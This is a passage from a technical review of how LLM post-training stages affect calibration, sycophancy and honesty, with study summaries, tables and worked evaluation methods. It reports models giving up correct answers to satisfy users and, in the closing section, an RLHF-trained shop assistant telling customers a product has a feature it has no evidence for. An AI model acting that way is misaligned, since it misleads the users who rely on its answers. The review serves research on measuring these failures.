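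That last result is limited evidence about RLHF. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA prevented most of the damage in their instruction-tuning experiments, so it may also have limited the effect of RLHF. They also started RLHF from a model that instruction tuning had already made overconfident. Finally, GPT-4 ranked the answers, so the experiment did not test RLHF with human rankings.

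### Evidence from stage checkpoints and model pairs

Nakkiran and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the two stages. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after both SFT and DPO. They measured calibration by the meaning of full-sentence answers and found that the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

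Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how each training stage penalizes errors. Pretraining and SFT use a loss that penalizes misplaced confidence. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it can lower its loss by becoming less confident in those cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also argue, without a full proof, that a model makes such adjustments during pretraining if they are easy to learn. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives, which don't push a model back toward calibration.

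The explanation applies only to questions like those in the training data. SFT on a small, narrow set of instructions doesn't guarantee good calibration on exam questions, which may be why Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning was harmful. The two studies also used different models, data and measures of confidence, so they don't establish which stage usually harms calibration more.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison, testing six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU. Each post-trained model was run with and without its chat template to separate the effect of training from the effect of format. The table shows the ECE from answer probabilities, in percentage points.

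| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template | Accuracy gain without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | +7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | +1.4 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 | +3.7 |

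Post-training added 13.1 points of calibration error on average, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points at the same time, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement. The paper calls the 13.1 points the effect of instruction tuning, but the figure covers all of post-training.

Models also vary widely around this average. Post-training without the template added 2 points to the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B and 32 points to that of Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, calibration worsened more in the smaller model. A result from one model pair is therefore a poor predictor of the result for another, even on the same questions.

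Gemma 3 4B could hardly have become more overconfident. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, and Gemma 3 4B's ECE matches the 41.9% of questions it got wrong. This match also suggests that the table covers only each model's top answer, although the paper says it used all four options. With all four, an always-certain model's ECE would be about half as large.

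ECE was also higher than in the base models on the other measures of confidence. With the template, it averaged 28.8 points for P(True), compared with 9.6 for the base models, and 60.8 for stated percentages, compared with 39.3. These last two figures are higher partly because the researchers asked for a confidence in each of the four options in turn. A model that answered "90%" every time would have an ECE of 65 points, since only one option in four is right.

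A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. This is the reverse of sycophancy, which would favor the user's answer. If an evaluator asks a post-trained model to rate its own previous reply but gives the base model the question and answer as plain text, the comparison will mix this effect with the effect of training.

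### A dissenting result from 2024

How much calibration a model loses may depend on how the evaluator measures uncertainty. In *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, Wang and Holmes (2024) revisited a 2023 experiment by Tian and colleagues in which instruction tuning raised the ECE by 10 to 20 points on three question-answering tests. The earlier study used token probabilities, while Wang and Holmes sampled ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o mini rate how consistent they were as answers to that question. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B lost much less calibration, except on TruthfulQA. Wang and Holmes concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the harm.

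Variation in wording could explain part of the difference, because a token-based measure counts changes in phrasing as uncertainty. But the choice of model probably matters too. In the 2026 comparison, which did use answer probabilities, Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest loss of the six pairs. Nakkiran and colleagues, who also grouped answers by meaning, found many post-trained models overconfident across more than 650 tests of different models, prompts and datasets. Overconfidence therefore remains when answers are grouped by meaning, though it may be smaller in some models.

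### Why post-training can make a model overconfident

One possible cause is that reward models favor answers with high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each answer in pairs of better and worse answers. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently scored the one with high confidence above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. Attaching high confidence to the worse answer and low confidence to the better one also made the models choose the worse answer much more often.

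The researchers then retrained a reward model to favor high confidence only on good answers, and used it to train Llama 3 8B. On all six tests without written reasoning, the stated-confidence ECE was 2 to 15 points lower than for a control that had the same prompts but the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence, but weaker evidence about raters, because preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The reward model may have extended a general preference for assured answers to these scores, even though no rater had judged text containing them.

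Preference collapse could have the same effect without any bias toward confident wording. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model trained to favor one answer too strongly in each preference pair also puts nearly all its probability on one option in multiple-choice questions. The four preference-trained models they tested had an ECE between 14 and 20 points on a mixture of three exams. However, they chose those models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent, so the range is not typical of preference training in general.

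Grading can also reward overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. In RLVR, a program that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else creates the same incentive without a rater.

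### A test with no right answers

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) helps separate these causes because its tasks had no right answer for a rater to misjudge. Jang, Kim and Lee asked models to choose options at random in given proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the distance between the requested and actual proportions on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always chose A would score 0.30 in this example.

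In OLMo 2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. About two fifths of the total increase came during SFT, before preference training began. The researchers also scaled the weight change from base to SFT to less or more than its full size. The distance grew with the size of the change and reached 0.410 at 125%.

More training alone did not have this effect. Qwen2.5 Coder, made by further pretraining the Qwen2.5 base model, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0.540. Mistral 7B v0.3 also got worse, from 0.20 to 0.45, after post-training that its developers describe as supervised, without RLHF.

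These distances show that post-training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer even when no answer is better than another. They are not calibration errors, and a model could fail at this task while remaining calibrated on factual questions. GPT-4o also retained the information needed for the task, since its average distance was only 0.03 when it could write out the proportions, compared with about 0.5 when it had to choose one option at a time.

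### How sharpening affects domains unequally

Sharpening is the concentration of probability on the top answer. It can raise overconfidence by different amounts in different domains, even if post-training treats every domain alike.

Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated on questions with two possible answers, and post-training multiplies the log-odds of its favored answer by 2.5. A confidence of 60% (log-odds of 0.405) becomes 73.4% (log-odds of 1.014). The favored answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

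| Accuracy and original confidence | Confidence after sharpening | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.4% | 13.4 points |
| 75% | 94.0% | 19.0 points |
| 90% | 99.6% | 9.6 points |

If the weakly rated domain starts at 75% and the strongly rated one at 90%, D is 19.0 − 9.6 = +9.4 points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for an effect of poor rating. If they start at 60% and 75% instead, D is −5.6 points. Overconfidence grows most on moderately difficult questions, because a model already near 100% has little room to become more confident, and one at 50% has no favored answer to become more confident in.

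Measuring confidence in log-odds doesn't solve the problem here. Sharpening adds 1.65 to the log-odds at 75% confidence and 3.30 at 90%, so D for the first pair of domains becomes −1.65. Its sign has reversed, although raters had no effect on either result.

Preference training can sharpen a model even when raters don't prefer wrong answers. At the ideal end point of training, the log-odds between two answers equal the original log-odds plus the reward gap divided by beta. Suppose raters choose the model's favored answer exactly as often as the model does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap then equals the original log-odds, so training multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1/beta, which is 2.5 when beta is 2/3. The model becomes overconfident by different amounts in different domains, even though the raters are as well informed as the model in all of them.

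### Fitting one temperature to all domains

An evaluator can remove a uniform sharpening effect by fitting one temperature to all domains together. They first split each domain's questions in half. On the first halves, they find the temperature that maximizes the average log probability of the right answers, weighting every domain equally. They apply that temperature to the second halves and calculate overconfidence in each domain. They repeat this for the base model, which usually needs a temperature close to 1, and compute D from the adjusted figures.

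In the example above, a temperature of 2.5 restores every domain exactly, and D becomes zero. In the next table, the weakly rated domain has extra overconfidence. The base model was perfectly calibrated in both domains, and accuracy did not change.

| | Weakly rated | Strongly rated | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 90.0% | |
| Confidence after post-training | 97.8% | 99.6% | |
| Overconfidence before adjustment | +22.8 | +9.6 | +13.2 |
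| Confidence at the fitted temperature of 2.86 | 79.0% | 87.2% | |
| Overconfidence after adjustment | +4.0 | −2.8 | +6.8 |

About half of the original D came from uniform sharpening. The fitted temperature is a compromise between the two domains, so it leaves one slightly overconfident and the other slightly underconfident. The evaluator should interpret the difference between the domains, not the remaining overconfidence in either one. Fitting a separate temperature for each domain would remove the difference under study.

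Whether one temperature is enough depends on the model. Kadavath and colleagues' three tests suggest that one can be enough. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature on a mixture of three exams (MMLU, medical questions from MedMCQA and school science questions from OpenBookQA) and also applied it to ARC-Challenge, a separate science test. The table shows the ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Three exams, before and after | ARC-Challenge, before and after |
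|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 19.5 to 11.3 | 12.1 to 6.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 to 6.0 | 8.5 to 2.2 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 to 6.7 | 13.3 to 11.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 to 8.0 | 13.2 to 9.9 |

Between 6 and 11 points of error remained on the exams used to fit the temperature. On ARC-Challenge, the adjustment removed about three quarters of Vicuna's error but only an eighth of Olmo 2's. Poor rating is unlikely to explain that contrast, since ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA both cover school science. A difference between domains that remains after the adjustment is a better starting point than the raw difference, but it still needs an explanation. The SFT data, the prompt format or the mix of easy and hard questions could all have produced it.

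Temperature adjustment applies directly only to confidence that comes from probabilities or repeated samples. For confidence stated as a percentage, an evaluator can convert the percentages to log-odds and fit a divisor in the same way. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator must first replace them with values such as 1% and 99%, and the result may depend on the values chosen.

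### Results by subject

Zhu and colleagues found that calibration changed in similar ways for predicting ordinary text, recalling facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions. This is weak evidence against a large difference between domains, at least for a small 2023 model. Newer results show clearer differences between subjects, but most of these differences have explanations that don't involve raters.

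Changes in accuracy are one such explanation. Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after RLHF with an ordinary reward model. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell on four of six tests without written reasoning and on five of six with it, although they summarize the result as a loss of calibration. The next table covers three of the six tests, all with written reasoning. The last column assumes the model was overconfident at every confidence level, in which case average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

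| Test | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Implied change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +19.1 | −18.0 | +1.1 |
| Professional subjects from MMLU | +3.9 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.6 | +2.9 | +2.3 |

On GSM8K, the model was almost certain of its answers both before and after RLHF, and its calibration improved mainly because it got more of them right. With the professional subjects as the weakly rated domain and GSM8K as the strongly rated one, D is +14.7 points for ECE. D for confidence is −0.5 points, so nearly all of the difference comes from accuracy. An evaluator who reports D for accuracy and for ECE as separate findings may be counting the same change twice. Reporting the changes in accuracy and average confidence side by side avoids this.

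Written reasoning creates another difference between mathematics and fact recall. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, for example, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. They suggest that a model can't predict its own answer before working through the problem, so pretraining can't easily correct its confidence. This is less of a problem for trivia questions.

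The same sharpening can improve calibration in mathematics and damage it in trivia. Suppose a base model has 75% confidence in both subjects, with an accuracy of 95% in mathematics and 75% in trivia. Sharpening by a factor of 2.5 raises its confidence to 94% in both. ECE falls from 20 points to 1 in mathematics and rises from 0 to 19 in trivia. With trivia as the weakly rated domain, D is +38 points when computed from ECE, but zero when computed from overconfidence, which keeps its sign and rises by 19 points in both subjects.

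Models also favor their own answers more on some tests than on others, and the ranking of the tests depends on the measure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that placing an answer in the model's own turn raised the ECE of P(True) by 14 points on GSM8K, 10 on MMLU and 7 on TruthfulQA. For stated percentages, the increases on the same tests were 8, 18 and 6 points, respectively. A D between mathematics and general knowledge could therefore change sign when the evaluator switches measures.

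TruthfulQA comes closest to the pattern the rating hypothesis predicts. It was the exception in Wang and Holmes's study because calibration on it got clearly worse. It was also the only one of six tests on which RLHF raised the ECE of Leng and colleagues' Llama model when the model reasoned before answering. But when the same model answered directly, its ECE on TruthfulQA fell by 3.6 points. Neither study measured how well raters judge such questions, and Wang and Holmes compared only a base model with a finished one. A stronger test would measure overconfidence on TruthfulQA at the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model, after fitting a single temperature, and compare it with rater accuracy on the same questions.

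## Measuring changes in sycophancy and honesty

The rating hypothesis predicts sycophancy more directly than any other error, because a rater who shares a user's misconception may prefer the answer that confirms it. But researchers disagree about whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy, partly because they use the word for different behaviors. Before comparing domains, an evaluator has to decide which behavior to measure.

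### The case for preference training

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues (2023) for the usual explanation of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants on four kinds of task. They also analyzed Anthropic's human preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The study shows what raters like, but it tested only finished assistants, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the models were before preference training.

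Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' preferences would make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model's possible answers either agree with it or correct it. With a strong drift penalty, preference training makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the corrections. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, as with wrong answers in general.

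Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this reward gap. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is positive exactly when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over such pairs, are positive. This average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs (log-odds of +0.41 each) and 1% of the time in a tenth (−4.60). The average is −0.09, so training would make agreement slightly less common.

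Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's false belief. A preference for supportive answers could affect every subject about equally, in which case the subtraction in D would remove most of its effect. Shared misconceptions should do more harm in subjects that raters know poorly, and D can detect that pattern. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

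The researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement. They added a user's false belief to each question, had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the selected one sycophantic more often on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the others. Preference training could therefore raise or lower sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of questions.

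The preference data for Olmo 3 seem to favor correcting false premises. Blank and colleagues had a language model check every pair of answers for agreement with the user. When exactly one answer endorsed the user's premise, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true, but only 10.6% of the time if it was false. Olmo 3 7B still became more sycophantic during DPO, so a reward for agreement cannot be the only cause.

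### Conflicting results from base models

If preference training created sycophancy, base models should show little of it. According to Yao and colleagues, early studies disagreed on whether this is the case. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion or more parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of Perez and colleagues' opinion tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

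A newer study, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), supports nostalgebraist's position. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave five base models and their post-trained versions multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, which could be a suggested answer, a wrong worked example or a fake earlier reply from the model. They counted how often a model answered the plain question correctly but switched to the cue's answer when the cue was added. Four of the base models switched between 11 and 280 times, while their post-trained versions switched between about 5,200 and 7,150 times.

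The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model switched more often than its post-trained version (about 5,580 times versus about 3,680). Its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the result, though they could not test the idea.

The figures are counts rather than rates, so they could be low for a base model that answered few plain questions correctly in this format and had few right answers to abandon. The researchers also trained a classifier on the base models' internal activations to predict on which questions the post-trained version would switch its answer. For an explicit suggested answer, the classifier scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.54 when the prompt left out the suggestion. For the other kinds of cue, the scores averaged 0.54 with the cue and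 0.52 without it. The base models' activations therefore reflected an explicit suggestion to some extent, even though the models rarely followed it.

### Sycophancy at every training stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made the most complete comparison of training stages. They ran three tests on checkpoints from the training stages of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B. SmolLM3's preference stage used APO, a method closely related to DPO.

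The first test, SycEval, measures how often a model gives up a right answer after the user names a wrong one. The user may simply contradict the model or may add a claim of expertise, an invented argument or an invented citation. The second test, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. A score of 50% on this test is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy in replies to people seeking advice, which includes comforting them, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows the scores as percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

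| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final | Change during preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
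| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change over all nine was only +0.3 points. Every model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training and at least 85% of its final score. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

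Those shares make the later stages look less important than they were. On the opinion test, Olmo 3's score after SFT was 85% of its final score, but its margin above the neutral point of 50% was only 68% of the final margin. More than half of the rise from the base model, 11.7 of 21.9 points, came during the reinforcement learning stage that followed DPO. Since that stage used both automatic checks and a model's scores, the result doesn't show which kind of reward was responsible.

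The count of four in nine also depends on how the researchers averaged the ELEPHANT results. Their average includes only four of the seven measures for open-ended replies. One omitted measure is how often a model avoided giving direct guidance to people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. During DPO, this measure rose by 18.1 points in Olmo 3 and 15.7 in Tülu 3. If all seven measures are averaged, Tülu 3's score rises by 1.6 points instead of falling slightly, so preference training would have raised the score in five of the nine comparisons.

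The base scores are less reliable than the others. Only 15% to 48% of the base models' ELEPHANT replies were coherent and relevant, depending on the model and the questions, and the table uses only those. Counting every reply would lower the Olmo 3 base model's score from 52.9 to 36.9. SmolLM3 had an extra stage of reasoning training before SFT, which lowered its SycEval score to 24.5. SFT then more than doubled the score to 53.4, although the table appears to show that SFT reduced it.

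Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's activations associated with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. The average was similar for SFT and preference data, but SFT supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were SFT datasets.

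This evidence is weaker than the scores at each stage. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring datasets consisted of mathematics problems about invented people, so the direction may partly reflect a friendly style. Preference training also uses the difference between two answers, and the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have influenced the SFT data indirectly, through the preference-trained models that generated much of it.

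### Sycophancy in mathematics and medicine

SycEval uses mathematics problems from GSM8K and medical questions from MedQuAD, so its results can be used to calculate a difference-in-differences. The next table shows how often each model gave up a correct initial answer.

| Model | Subject | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 25.2% |
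| SmolLM3 | Medicine | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| Olmo 3 | Mathematics | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Medicine | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 | Mathematics | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Tülu 3 | Medicine | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 71.9% |

Yang and colleagues did not measure how well raters judged medicine or mathematics. If we assume, for illustration, that raters judged medicine poorly and mathematics well, D is the change in medicine minus the change in mathematics, in percentage points.

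| Model | Base to SFT | During preference training | Preference training to final | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +48.5 | +3.8 | +2.2 | +54.5 |
| Olmo 3 | +32.5 | −11.1 | −7.7 | +13.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +45.4 | −5.1 | +0.4 | +40.7 |

By the end of SFT, D had reached nearly its full base-to-final value in SmolLM3 and exceeded that value in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. During preference training, D was negative in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts if medicine is the weakly rated subject. An evaluator with only the base and final models would see a large positive D in all three families and might blame the raters.

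Combining the published 95% margins gives +3.8 ± 4.7 for SmolLM3, −11.1 ± 4.9 for Olmo 3 and −5.1 ± 4.5 for Tülu 3. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each question received several user replies and the published margins are about as narrow as they would be if every reply were an independent observation. D has the same sign in log-odds at both of the first two stages in every model.

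Prompt format may explain part of the large D before preference training. In the base models' prompts, the label "Revised Answer:" followed the user's objection, which may have made the models more likely to change their answer. The post-trained models received the objection as an ordinary message. If the label had a larger effect in mathematics than in medicine, it would make D too high.

The set of questions changes too, because each model faces objections only on questions it first answered correctly. Blank and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by using 1,000 exam questions that all their models answered correctly. The two subjects also differ in how a model can check its answers, since it can recalculate a number but may have no comparable way to verify a paragraph about a disease.

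A model may give up right answers less often only because it has become less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. SycEval tests for this by also having the user correct wrong answers. On medical questions, DPO made Olmo 3 give up right answers 4.5 points less often, but also accept valid corrections 8.3 points less often. In mathematics, Tülu 3 improved on both measures. It gave up right answers 4.6 points less often after DPO, and the share of valid corrections it accepted rose from 43.3% to 73.5%. An evaluator should compute D both for objections to right answers and for corrections of wrong ones.

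### Lead and push

Whether a claim changes a model's answer depends on how firmly the model favored that answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated these two factors in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, mostly using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and recorded the probability of each option. They then calculated two quantities:

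lead = log probability of the model's own answer − log probability of the suggested answer, without the claim

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The lead measures how firmly the model favors its own answer, and the push measures how far the claim moves the model. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. The table gives a hypothetical example with two options.

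| | Lead without the claim | Push | Lead with the claim | Probability of own answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% to 38% | Switches |
| Post-trained model | 5 | 3 | 2 | 99% to 88% | Keeps its answer |

The claim shifted the post-trained model's log-odds twice as much as the base model's, but only the base model changed its answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make it seem that post-training had made the model harder to influence.

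Real models showed a similar pattern. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times larger, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When the claim was in the prompt, the post-trained models switched answers less often than their base models, even though the claim pushed them at least as much. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models in six families. According to Yao and colleagues, it also found that instruction tuning mainly strengthened models' preference for their answers, rather than reducing how far a claim pushed them.

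Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt. Every base model gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's statement influenced it more than the same statement from a stranger who is almost always wrong. They checked ten such comparisons for each base model and its post-trained descendants on four question sets, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training increased the differences between sources severalfold in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in models built on Llama 3.1.

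Some of the push from the professor's statement has nothing to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the right answer, but it produced a push 50% to 100% as large. To measure deference, an evaluator should subtract the push produced by a neutral mention like this from the push produced by the professor's statement.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the lead. The base models gave up at most 20% of their right answers in every fifth, except for Qwen2.5 in the two fifths with the smallest leads. The finished post-trained models gave up more than half of their right answers in the fifth with the smallest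 leads, and between 6% and 52% in the fifth with the largest.

Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, post-trained models switched answers on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the user sent the same sentence after the models had answered, they switched on 61% to 100%. Most of the models were only slightly less likely to switch when their original answer had a large lead. Yao and colleagues therefore call this behavior compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would change firmly held answers less often.

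This distinction explains part of the earlier disagreement. Perez and colleagues measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt and found it in base models, while many later studies measured how finished assistants respond to an objection. The claim that base models resist objections is less certain. The base models in Yang and colleagues' study gave up 59% to 78% of their right answers, and Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which small base models gave way to a bare challenge about half the time. Base models have little or no training in holding a conversation, so these results may depend heavily on the test's format.

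It also helps reconcile two results for Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues used eleven objections that did not name an alternative answer, such as "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong". The share of right answers that Olmo 3 7B abandoned rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. In the study by Yang and colleagues, where the user always named a wrong answer, the share rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The SFT model apparently already gave way often when the user named an alternative, and DPO made it give way much more often to objections without one.

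All three studies found that the rate fell during DPO in Tülu 3. Yao and colleagues found that it rose in OLMo 2, and the other two studies found that it rose in Olmo 3. The effect of preference training on this behavior thus seems to depend on the developer's data and methods.

### Which measure to use across domains

Raw answer-change rates can produce a misleading D even when the two domains start with the same rate. In the next example, the leads are spread evenly over the ranges shown, and a claim pushes the model equally in both domains.

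| | Weakly rated | Strongly rated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, leads | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Base model, push | 2 | 2 |
| Base model, answers changed | 50% | 50% |
| Post-trained model, leads | 0 to 8 | 0 to 20 |
| Post-trained model, push | 3 | 3 |
| Post-trained model, answers changed | 37.5% | 15% |

The rate falls by 12.5 points in the weakly rated domain and by 35 points in the strongly rated one, so D is +22.5 points. The push rises by one in both domains, so D for the push is zero. The whole difference comes from larger leads in the strongly rated domain, which extra training on mathematics could produce without any rater. An evaluator who saw only the rates could wrongly conclude that poor rating had preserved sycophancy in the weakly rated domain. The large D between mathematics and medicine in the previous tables may have a similar origin, but Yang and colleagues did not measure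 leads.

For claims in the prompt, the best main measure is therefore the push at equal lead. The evaluator takes questions that both models answer correctly and groups them by lead, such as 0 to 1 log-odds and 1 to 2 log-odds. In each group, they average the push for each model and domain and subtract the push that a neutral mention produces. They then average the groups, using the same weights for every model and domain, and calculate D. Leads must be matched in log-odds, not by rank within each model, because the fifth of a base model's answers with the largest leads may still have smaller leads than a typical answer from the post-trained model.

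Sometimes the two models' leads barely overlap. Yao and colleagues found that typical leads in base models stayed between 2 and 5 even at 72 billion parameters, while those of two post-trained 7-billion-parameter models were above 10 in the chat format. When the overlap is this small, the comparison covers only the few questions in the shared range, which may be unusual for one of the models. Starting from the SFT checkpoint instead of the base model should give more overlap.

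Even the push depends on how sharp a model's probabilities are. Sharpening multiplies the lead and the push by the same factor. In the first example, post-training made the lead five times larger but the push only twice as large, so the post-trained model moved less relative to its lead than the base model did. The evaluator can check the effect of sharpness by fitting one temperature per model across all domains, as for calibration, and recalculating the push. If D changes sign, the data do not show in which domain claims gained more influence.

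To test how a model responds when a user objects to its answer, the evaluator can measure the share of right answers it gives up at equal lead. Bare objections and objections that name an alternative need separate results, because post-trained models react very differently to them. The SFT checkpoint is again a safer starting point than the base model. The OLMo 2 base model, for example, often stopped answering with a letter after the objection, so Yao and colleagues had to leave it out of this test.

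The raw rate is still worth reporting because users are affected by the answers a model gives, not by its leads. But it can't show whether a difference between domains comes from how much the model defers to users or from how firmly it held its answers. The measures based on leads cover only the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, and a model that reasons in writing or explains its answer at length may respond differently.

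### Honesty when the user has made no claim

Sycophancy tests cover only errors that the user has suggested or invited. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested whether RLHF also makes a model say pleasant things it has no basis for. In its simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular product feature but can see only the prices. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or nothing about the feature. The researchers compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

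| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

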